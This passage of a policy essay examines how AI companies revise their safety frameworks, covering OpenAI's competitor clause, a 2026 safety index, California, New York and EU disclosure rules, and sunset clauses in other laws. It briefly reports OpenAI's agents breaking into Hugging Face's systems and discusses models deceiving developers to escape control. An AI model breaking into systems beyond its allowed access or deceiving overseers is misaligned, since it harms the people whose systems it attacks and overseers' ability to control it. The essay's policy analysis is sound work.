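All three have always kept their promise. If they had instead measured every change against the original 100 units, with a lifetime allowance of 10 each, the total could never have passed 130.

The example assumes that every company loosens its safeguards as far as its rule allows and that none improves them. It also gives the companies a looser rule than OpenAI's. Under OpenAI's clause, a company must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, so companies bound by it could not keep loosening their safeguards endlessly in response to each other. If the rival's filter let through 10 dangerous requests in 100 and OpenAI's let through one, OpenAI could let through at most nine, and only if it also met the other conditions. It could go further only if the rival did. Three companies with identical clauses could not start a decline by themselves, but a single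 careless developer without such a clause could lead all three to lower their safeguards nearly to its own level.

The condition about overall risk should limit this, but how much depends on the baseline, which OpenAI does not specify. If OpenAI compares overall risk with the level after the rival's release, rather than the level before it, nearly any adjustment will look small.

Defenders of such clauses reply that fixed limits put the careful company at a disadvantage without making anyone safer. Once a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, criminals can use that one. The careful company's strict filters then stop few attacks but still block legitimate requests, which drives customers to the rival. If the careful company falls far enough behind, less careful companies will build the most advanced models. OpenAI's framework includes a version of this argument,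 that a rival's release could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

This reply is fairly persuasive for misuse, because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. It is much less persuasive for the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, because an OpenAI model that breaks into another company's systems does additional damage whatever xAI or Google DeepMind has released. Yet OpenAI's clause covers all the tracked categories, including self-improvement. A narrower clause could let a company relax its filters against misuse without relaxing its safeguards against misaligned models.

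OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced Astra's release, and instead justified the release by citing its own safeguards. The clause may still influence other companies, because they know that weaker safeguards elsewhere could give OpenAI grounds to lower its own.

### The July 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, regularly grades AI companies on safety. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers relied mainly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that five companies completed. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

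Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. No company scored higher than a C- for preventing existential catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. Some cited conditions that depended on competitors. Reviewers described this as moving the goalposts and thought it had undermined safety frameworks in general.

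The finding groups rather different changes. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, whereas OpenAI's framework still requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards, subject to the competitor clause. "Weakened" fairly describes OpenAI's change, but "voided" would be too strong.

The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, who all have serious concerns about advanced AI, and the institute has long called for tougher action. A different panel might have given higher grades. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safeguards. These points affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which readers can check by comparing successive versions of the frameworks. The index came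 out in July, so it does not cover OpenAI's partial pause in August.

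## Laws that require AI companies to disclose changes to their safety frameworks

Until recently, AI companies could decide whether to disclose changes to their safety frameworks. Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework, follow it and justify any material change. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accept comparable ones in Europe.

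Both state laws cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The safety chapter of the EU code applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

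### What each law requires

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that count | Material modifications | Material modifications | Any update |
| What the company must produce | The new framework and a justification | The new framework and a justification | The new framework and a changelog explaining how and why it changed |
| Who receives it | The public, on the company's website | The public, on the company's website | The EU's AI Office, without redactions; sometimes the public, in summary |
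| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days after internal approval |
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to think it has become inadequate |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | For breaching the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

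The American laws are similar because New York rewrote its own to be closer to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the new version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new version closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework, while SB 53 only requires it to describe its approach. New York will also have an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law and make rules under it.

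Under the EU code, the AI Office sees a company's whole framework, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California and New York require companies to publish the framework itself. Companies may redact it to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

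The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, while 3% of a year's revenue would be $600 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so a campaign group that finds a violation has to persuade that office to sue.

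### Replacing "will" with "may"

Suppose a company's framework contains the sentence "We will commission external testing before we release a new frontier model," and the company replaces "will" with "may".

In California, the company would first have to decide whether this edit was a material modification, a term SB 53 does not define (DLA Piper, 2025). The Attorney General could argue that the edit removes a duty the company could have been fined for neglecting. The company could reply that it still intends to commission tests and has only clarified that it has discretion. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger, but the company makes the initial judgement.

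If a company treats a change to its framework as material, SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The company does not have to notify the Attorney General, mark the altered word or invite comments. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so a sentence about the need for flexibility might be enough. If the company treats the change as immaterial, it need not give a reason, and readers would have to compare the two versions to find the change. Nobody outside the company can block the change in either case. The Attorney General could sue afterwards over a missing justification, but would have to show that the change was material.

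Whenever the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report disclosing how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. If it stopped commissioning outside tests, attentive readers could see that in the next report even if they had missed the edit to the framework.

From January 2027, the answer in New York will be nearly the same. The Attorney General could also argue that a bare "may" does not meet the requirement to describe testing "in detail", because it does not explain when the company will commission tests or who decides. The new state office could require companies by rule to send it their frameworks, which would help officials compare versions, but it could not reject a framework.

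The EU code is stricter. The version hosted on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page would require the company to explain the edit in its changelog and give the AI Office the new text within five business days. The edit would also have less effect, because the code has its own rules on outside evaluators, which the company cannot remove by rewriting its framework. A signatory that releases a model without involving outside evaluators must explain to the AI Office which of two permitted exceptions applied. After release, it must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company could withdraw from the code, but it would then have to satisfy the AI Act by other means. The Commission cannot veto the framework's wording, but it can demand information and, as a last resort,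 have a model recalled.

In the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, OpenAI states only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent evaluators. OpenAI did not have to justify this weak wording as a change, because it was in the first version. xAI made some of its commitments less specific in 2025, before SB 53 was in force.

### Revising first

Both state laws penalize a company for breaking its own framework, but the company writes the framework and can remove a commitment it expects to break.

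For example, the company in the hypothetical might approve its edit on Monday 1 March 2027 and release a model without external testing the next day. The release would have violated the old wording but probably not the new wording, and the company would have until 31 March to publish the new framework and its reasons. Customers could use the model for four weeks before the company published the rule that allowed its release. The company would have to give the AI Office the new framework by 8 March, and would normally give it a report on the model by the day of release.

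This tactic carries some legal risk. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If, on 2 March, the company's website still promised external testing, the Attorney General could argue that the promise had become misleading. The law excuses statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith, but the company would struggle to use this defence for a promise it had already cancelled. A cautious company would therefore publish the new text before the release. Critics could then connect the change to the release, but publishing the text would not prevent either.

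The law lets companies decide what their safety frameworks contain. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who considers this lack of detailed rules arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Making commitments hard to revise could also backfire by encouraging companies to make vaguer ones from the start.

### What a revision cannot remove

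Under SB 53, every framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must also describe how it revisits and updates the framework. It cannot drop a topic, but it can change what it promises on each one. For instance, if it doubled the capability level at which its safeguards begin, it would still meet the requirement to describe a threshold.

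Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, the non-profit watchdog for which Gallagher writes. He told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His summary leaves out some duties that a company cannot remove by revising its plan, such as reporting critical safety incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. But it fairly describes the rules on frameworks, and the RAISE Act prescribes little more.

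The EU code specifies considerably more. Signatories must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. They must also allow a safety margin and may proceed with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

These requirements limit what a company can quietly drop. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in 2025, but it includes harmful manipulation in the document it uses for EU purposes. That document sets no tiers for the risk and calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory". This seems to fall short of the code, unless the fuller version for the AI Office contains the missing tiers.

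Even under the code, the company decides where each tier begins. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample written for an imaginary developer, and its November version includes a key showing which passages come from the code, from SB 53 or from neither. One tier in the August version covers models that can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR notes that the code does not prescribe the sample's tiers or their safeguards. A developer could later change eight hours to sixteen, and the tier would be just as measurable.

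The code guards against such a change mainly by requiring the framework to be "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers themselves accept as the best available. If most providers loosened their methods together, that part of the standard could weaken too, though outside research would still count towards the state of the art.

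### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety frameworks. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. Both companies kept their older policies, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which describe their own approach and can go beyond legal requirements.

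OpenAI's rules for changing its legal framework follow the laws fairly closely. The Safety Advisory Group and several executives can propose updates, and the legal department oversees the process. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which leaves it unclear whether either can refuse them. OpenAI promises to record the changes and its reasons in a changelog within 30 days, and to assess the framework at least once a year. For more detail on how OpenAI decides to release models, the framework cites an appendix of the Preparedness Framework without giving a version. A revision of that appendix could therefore change the practice that the legal framework describes, as can happen with an undated reference in a technical standard.

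Anthropic has designated its compliance framework as its framework under SB 53, so the same statutory 30-day rule applies to it. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In explaining this arrangement, it wrote that SB 53 ensured that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from the voluntary policy. It announced the change publicly and explained its reasons at length, though SB 53 probably did not require it to do either. Anthropic also chooses to keep a changelog for that policy.

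A company can therefore probably weaken its voluntary policy without any legal notice under SB 53. The Attorney General could object that a company cannot choose which of its protocols count, since SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and both voluntary policies fit that description. But the law requires "a" framework, and each company can point to a document it has named as its framework. A second objection is that the ban on misleading statements is not limited to the legal framework. This would help if a company broke a voluntary promise while still advertising it, but not if it openly deleted the promise without giving a reason.

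OpenAI's promised revision of its Preparedness Framework will soon test the 30-day rule. Some rules appear in both this voluntary framework and OpenAI's legal framework. For example, the legal framework's highest tier for cyberattacks uses nearly the same words as the voluntary framework's Critical level, so changing only the voluntary definition would leave OpenAI with two inconsistent standards. The voluntary framework also explicitly commits OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal framework only implies something similar, by stating that a model may be approved for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI could therefore weaken the explicit commitment more easily, without changing the document to which the 30-day rule clearly applies.

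Gallagher argues that Anthropic puts its detailed promises in a voluntary policy with no legal force, and vague ones in the compliance framework that binds the company. She describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The companies can reply that a separate voluntary policy lets them set ambitious goals without risking a fine for each one they miss. That is a reasonable case for having two documents, but it does not justify letting a company weaken the more protective one without notice.

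### METR and Watchtower

Outsiders do some of the checking that the laws leave out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* places extracts from 12 companies' policies beside the relevant passages of the EU code and SB 53. In the December 2025 edition, nine of the 12 policies had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. The comparison helps readers find missing elements, but counts like these would not reveal most drift. For example, if a company replaced "will" with "may" in its section on external testing, the count of policies with such a section would stay the same.

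The Midas Project's Watchtower looks for individual changes and violations. Gallagher summarizes its recent findings on four companies:

- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with High cybersecurity ability. Watchtower concluded that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not fully applied. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not find the wording ambiguous.
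- **Google** updated its Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026, raising its score on a reasoning benchmark to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later that Google had done further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Watchtower to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.
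- **xAI** included a threshold on honesty in its August 2025 framework, under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. About a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding.
- **Anthropic** drew criticism for its separate compliance framework and for dropping the pause commitment.

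Only the Anthropic case involved a change to a company's rules. In the other three, Watchtower complained that a company had read an unchanged rule narrowly or ignored it, which no changelog would have revealed. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules and chose these examples to support its argument, so the cases do not show how often companies break their frameworks. In their replies, OpenAI and xAI mainly disputed what their own rules meant, and neither state law provides an independent body to settle such disputes before a release.

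### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Midas Project alleged in February that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". As of early December, the office does not appear to have brought any public case under SB 53. If a similar dispute arose now, OpenAI could answer that the Preparedness Framework is no longer the relevant document, because the company has since named another one as its legal framework.

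In the most serious incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI disclosed this itself, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites reporting by Politico that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. It generally requires death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this makes catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

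Officials turned instead to older laws, such as those on consumer protection and data privacy. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from the company. In their letter of 4 August, the State attorneys general (2026) wrote that the company might have broken both state and federal laws, among them those that protect consumers and personal data. Consumer protection laws commonly ban deceptive claims, so they might also apply to a company that advertises a voluntary safety policy but does not follow it.

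The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, but it does not appear to have announced any fines as of early December. New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027.

### How the laws themselves can change

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers. The department can only recommend changes, and the Legislature would have to amend the law to adopt them. The yearly report need not cover the ten topics, the 30-day rule or the penalties.

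The definition of a frontier model matters most at present. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the law may not require the company to apply its framework to them, though the company can still choose to. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for developers that have models above 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers. OpenAI, which opposed an earlier version of California's law, now also wants the state to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web.

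New York's new office can add reporting or publication duties by regulation, a lighter procedure than amending the Act. It could later withdraw a duty it had added, but it cannot repeal the ones in the Act. From 2028, its annual report must also include any changes to the Act that the office recommends.

The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. Among other remedies, they suggested raising the threshold. That would focus the AI Office on the most capable models, but companies whose models fell below the new threshold might no longer have to report framework changes.

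SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove the state duties altogether. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House revived the idea of preemption on 20 March 2026, a week before Hochul signed New York's amendment. Gallagher reports that it recommended preempting state AI laws without proposing any federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. Anthropic also wants a federal law, but one that would require companies to publish their frameworks and make it illegal to lie about following them.

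As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed either kind of law. If it adopted the White House's approach, companies would no longer have to justify framework changes to the American public. Companies that had signed the EU code would still have to explain the changes to the AI Office, which receives the full text in confidence.

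## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Under SB 53, a company that weakens its framework has to give its reasons once, and the weaker text then stays in force until somebody changes it. A sunset clause makes a rule or power lapse on a set date unless somebody renews it. Depending on what expires, the clause can prevent drift or remove protection all at once.

### What can expire

Legislators can put an expiry date on a safety rule, the power to amend it, an exemption from it, or a single relaxation of its wording.

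| What expires | If nobody acts | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| The safety rule | The duty ends | Falls |
| The power to amend the rule | The rule stays as it is | Cannot fall further by that route |
| An exemption from the rule | The rule applies to everyone again | Rises |
| A single relaxation | The stricter wording returns | Rises |

Suppose a rule requires developers to test their models every three months. If the rule expires, they can stop testing. If the regulator's power to amend the rule expires, the interval stays at three months. If an exemption for small developers expires, small developers have to start testing. If the regulator has allowed a six-month interval for one year only, the three-month interval returns after that year unless the regulator renews the relaxation. Whoever considers that renewal has to compare the relaxed rule with the original, because the original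 will otherwise return. Reviewers given a redline against the previous version do not have to make that comparison.

In 1994, the US Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) recounts that some members proposed making the ban permanent, but that it lapsed. The FDA's transitional exception for high-risk medical devices had the opposite problem, since it had no expiry date and lasted for decades.

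When a power to amend expires, regulators can no longer use it to strengthen rules or keep them current. If nobody could lower an outdated compute threshold, the result would be policy drift. The European Commission's five-year powers under the AI Act avoid this because they renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, but automatic renewal also removes most of the pressure that an expiry date creates.

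### The arithmetic of renewal

Suppose a legislature must renew a safety rule every five years, and each renewal succeeds with probability 0.8. The chance that the rule survives four renewals is

0.8^4 ≈ 0.41,

or about 41%. Renewal was the likely result every time, yet the rule has probably lapsed by the fourth vote. A permanent rule that opponents had a 5% chance of repealing in each period would have an 81% chance of surviving as long. For an exemption, the same renewal odds are more reassuring, since there is a 59% chance that full protection returns by the fourth vote.

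The calculation assumes that every rule has the same chance of renewal. If half of the rules are always renewed and the other half have a 60% chance at each vote, the average renewal rate at the first vote is still 80%, but about 56% of the rules survive all four votes.

Renewal votes can also cause drift by weakening the rules that survive. If supporters have to give up 5% of a rule's protection to win each vote, it keeps about 81% of its original protection after four renewals. If 41% of rules survive all four votes, the average protection left across all rules, including those that lapse, is about a third of the original (0.41 × 0.81 ≈ 0.33).

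### The theory and its critics

Jacob Gersen, a law professor, argues that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is whether they lapse or continue if the legislature does nothing. In practice, blocking a renewal usually takes less political effort than repealing a permanent law, because supporters of the expiring law must get a new one through every stage of the legislature.

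The default also affects how much a law is worth to the people who lobby for it. Suppose an exemption is worth *v* a year to a company, and the company values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before. In Gersen's model, a permanent exemption is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*). An *n*-year exemption is therefore worth a share 1 − *δ*^*n* of that amount. If *δ* is 0.9, a two-year exemption is worth 19% as much as a permanent one, and a ten-year exemption 65%. The company has less reason to lobby for the shorter exemption, but it will lobby again when the exemption expires. Gersen notes that legislators may gain more from a series of short deals than from one long deal.

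The case for sunsets in American politics dates back to the Constitution, which limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit by arguing that each vote would make Congress reconsider and give opponents a chance to alert the public. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously right, because legislators might examine a renewal less closely than a new law. He thinks temporary laws work best for newly recognized risks, where the first decision is likely to contain mistakes and early fears may fade. He prefers permanent laws where the first decision is likely to be right.

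AI fits Gersen's description of a new risk, but that description does not determine which provisions should expire. Legislators who doubt their first attempt at a safety rule could make the rule permanent, schedule a review, and set expiry dates only for exemptions from it.

In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2015) defends temporary rules against the charge that they make the law unpredictable. She argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society and so provide certainty in the long run. When regulators cannot predict what a new product will do, they can adopt a temporary rule, test it and review it. For technologies that may be dangerous, she also suggests "sunrise clauses", which set out safety measures in advance and give innovators time to prepare. The EU's high-risk duties for AI work in much this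 way. A weakness of the method is that legislators can postpone the start date, as they did with these duties in 2026.

Regulatory experiments also need to be able to show that a change has failed. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021) draws on the methods of field experiments to propose more transparent and objective designs for them. For a temporary relaxation of a safety rule, that would mean deciding beforehand what evidence would justify keeping the relaxation, and collecting the same evidence from companies still under the old rule.

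Kysar (2011) is much more critical of sunset provisions. In *Lasting legislation*, she argues that they do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. Setting a deadline does not ensure that an evaluation happens, and there may be less time to do one as the deadline approaches.

Supporters of a safety rule sometimes accept an expiry date to get it passed. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested whether such a date increases public support. They randomly assigned 1,639 American adults to read about a proposed law with no sunset, a fixed sunset, or a sunset that depended on an evaluation. The laws dealt with drug overdoses or the health of Medicaid patients, and had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. Sunsets did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative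 laws, but had no similar effect on conservatives' views of liberal laws.

The participants were members of the public, and legislators, who bargain for a living, may respond differently. Earlier research on Congress found that bills with sunset clauses were more likely to pass. Still, the experiment gives supporters of a safety rule reason to doubt that an expiry date will win many votes, and they would have to make their case again at every renewal.

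### US state agencies

In 1976 Colorado became the first state to pass a general sunset law, under which state agencies would close unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. Gersen writes that half the states followed, and some counts reach 36. Supporters mainly wanted to remove unnecessary agencies and regulations, not to protect safety rules. Enthusiasm faded quickly because reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. By 1990 about a dozen states had repealed or suspended their laws, including North Carolina, which ended its programme in 1981.

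Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar whom Gersen cites, guessed that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would have repealed anyway. But research on Tennessee found that sunset laws led legislators to review agencies more often.

Texas kept its law, passed in 1977, and has one of the most active programmes. Most agencies are reviewed every 12 years. Staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission study the agency, the commission holds hearings, and legislators then vote on a bill to continue the agency with changes. Since the programme began, Texas has closed around 40 agencies and merged around 50 into others. By the commission's own count, the legislature has adopted about four-fifths of its recommendations since 2001. Agencies are therefore revised much more often than they are abolished, which suggests that the reviews are more than a formality.

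Expiry dates can fail to bring about reform, as they did with the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas. The agency came up for renewal in 2011 and 2013, but legislators could not agree on reforms either time and extended it without them. The sunset review staff had recommended moving its enforcement hearings to an independent office, but the 2017 law that renewed the agency left this out.

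Also in 2017, Texas legislators failed to pass a routine bill to postpone the expiry of several agencies, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Hardly anyone wanted to abolish the board, but the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, had used the bill as leverage to get votes on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save the board. An expiry date on a safety regulator can give bargaining power to people who don't object to the regulator.

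The most recent statistical evidence, which concerns economic results, comes from research that Quandt published with T. Jones in 2025 and summarizes in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. Reviews of whole agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, though these varied a good deal between states. Sunsets on individual rules could also help, but only if legislators examined the rules seriously and the rules would otherwise lapse. Where nobody expects the rules to expire, Quandt writes, the dates become "symbolic deadlines". This creates a dilemma for safety rules, because the threat of expiry that makes legislators pay attention could also remove the protection.

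### Surveillance powers under the Patriot Act

Surveillance law has a longer record of expiry dates on government powers. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which made it easier for agencies to tap phones and obtain records. Section 215 of the act let them demand "any tangible thing" relevant to certain investigations. In privacy terms, such a power is like an exemption from a protective rule, and when it expires, the stricter rule returns.

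Congress set Section 215 and a provision on wiretaps to expire at the end of 2005. In 2004 it added a third expiring provision, on suspects with no known link to a foreign group. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists six extensions between 2005 and 2011. The March 2006 extension added limits. For example, investigators had to present facts showing that the records they wanted were relevant, and a senior FBI official had to approve requests for library records. The other five extensions, one of which was a section of a defence spending law, mostly just moved the expiry date.

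In 2013 newspapers reported that the National Security Agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under Section 215. Congress had extended the provision four times between December 2009 and May 2011. The expiry dates had made members vote, but they could not start a public debate because most of the public knew nothing about the secret programme.

The next expiry date, 1 June 2015, was more effective because people now knew what they were debating. The provisions lapsed for a day before Congress renewed them with new limits on surveillance. A further extension ran from December 2019 to 15 March 2020. The House then passed another renewal with modest reforms, but without a committee markup or floor amendments, according to the digital rights group EFF. The two chambers never agreed on a final bill, and the provisions lapsed.

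Two of the eight extensions in Liu's account added important new limits. The powers lapsed twice, once for a day and once for at least a year, although investigations begun before the expiry date could continue under the old rules.

### Section 702 and the lapse of June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also incidentally collect messages to and from Americans, and the FBI can search the data for Americans' messages without a warrant.

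Congress renewed Section 702 for five years in 2012 and for six in January 2018. In 2024 it renewed the law for only two years, made it stricter in some respects, and widened the range of companies that the government could order to help. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee and had voted against the 2024 renewal, later credited it with "something like 56 reforms", according to Holland & Knight (2026). One of the changes wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) counts 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The renewal cannot have caused the whole fall, because the FBI had already adopted those procedures.

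The 2024 renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. A five-year extension and an 18-month one both failed in the House, so Congress passed a stopgap to 30 April, as reported in Michigan Public's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up. The next day Congress passed a second stopgap, to 12 June. The Senate approved it by voice vote and the House then passed it by 261 to 111, according to The Washington Times (2026).

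Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that negotiators seemed close to a three-year renewal with moderate reforms when President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally supported Section 702 refused to renew it under him, several attempts in both chambers failed, and the law lapsed. As with the Texas Medical Board, the outcome depended partly on a separate dispute, though here the appointment did affect how far members trusted the government with the power.

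The lapse did not end surveillance immediately. A special court had approved a year of it in March, and the law's transition rules keep existing orders valid until they expire. The Brennan Center, which wants stronger privacy protections, dates the approval to 17 March, so collection can continue until March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the government will then generally need an individual court order for each target, unless Congress restores the law.

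Officials may also look for another way to keep using a power that has expired. In June two senior Republican senators asked the administration to find other ways to collect the intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order to fill the gap. An order that Congress never voted on could therefore replace a detailed statute as the basis for surveillance. Legislators who put an expiry date on a power need to check what else the government could use in its place.

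Supporters still want to restore Section 702 before the new Congress meets. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that they hoped to add it to the annual defence bill, and that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, names the Democrats Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner among those pushing for renewal. EFF and more than 25 other groups objected that adding it to the defence bill would bypass proper debate. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include it.

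Privacy groups see the lapse of Section 702 as restoring a protection, while the government sees it as removing one and says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the section. Many safety provisions raise the same disagreement, so legislators have to decide whose protection they care about most before they choose what should expire.

### Britain's plan for retained EU law

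After leaving the European Union, the UK kept thousands of EU rules in its own law, including many on food, chemicals and product safety. In September 2022 the government introduced a bill under which most of them would expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers acted to keep them. The bill would have let ministers postpone expiry for some rules to June 2026.

The government did not know how many rules it was dealing with. Its public list grew from about 2,400 to about 4,800 by May 2023 as officials found more. A rule that nobody had found could have expired without anyone deciding that it should. Civil servants would also have had to spend much of 2023 saving rules that nobody wanted to remove.

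In May 2023 the government abandoned the plan and reversed the default. The final Act listed 587 instruments for removal, about 12% of those on the government's list, and the rest stayed in force. Most were obsolete, but a few were disputed. The Office for Environmental Protection, an official watchdog, objected to removing the duty to prepare a national air pollution control programme. It could do so because the provision was on a published list. Under the original plan, it would have had to find the provision among thousands due to expire.

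The Act did keep a sunset on the power it gave ministers to revoke or replace retained EU law by regulation, which they could use only until 23 June 2026. This is a much safer use of an expiry date, since the rules themselves continue when the power ends.

### Reviews that leave the rule in force

A scheduled review avoids accidental expiry. Since 2015, British ministers who make regulations affecting business have had to include a duty to review them at least every five years, or explain why a review would not be appropriate. The reviewer must set out what the regulations were for, assess how far they have worked, and consider whether the aims still make sense and, if so, whether less burdensome rules could achieve them. The law does not require the reviewer to ask whether stricter rules would work better, so even a thorough review is more likely to lead to looser rules than to stricter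 ones.

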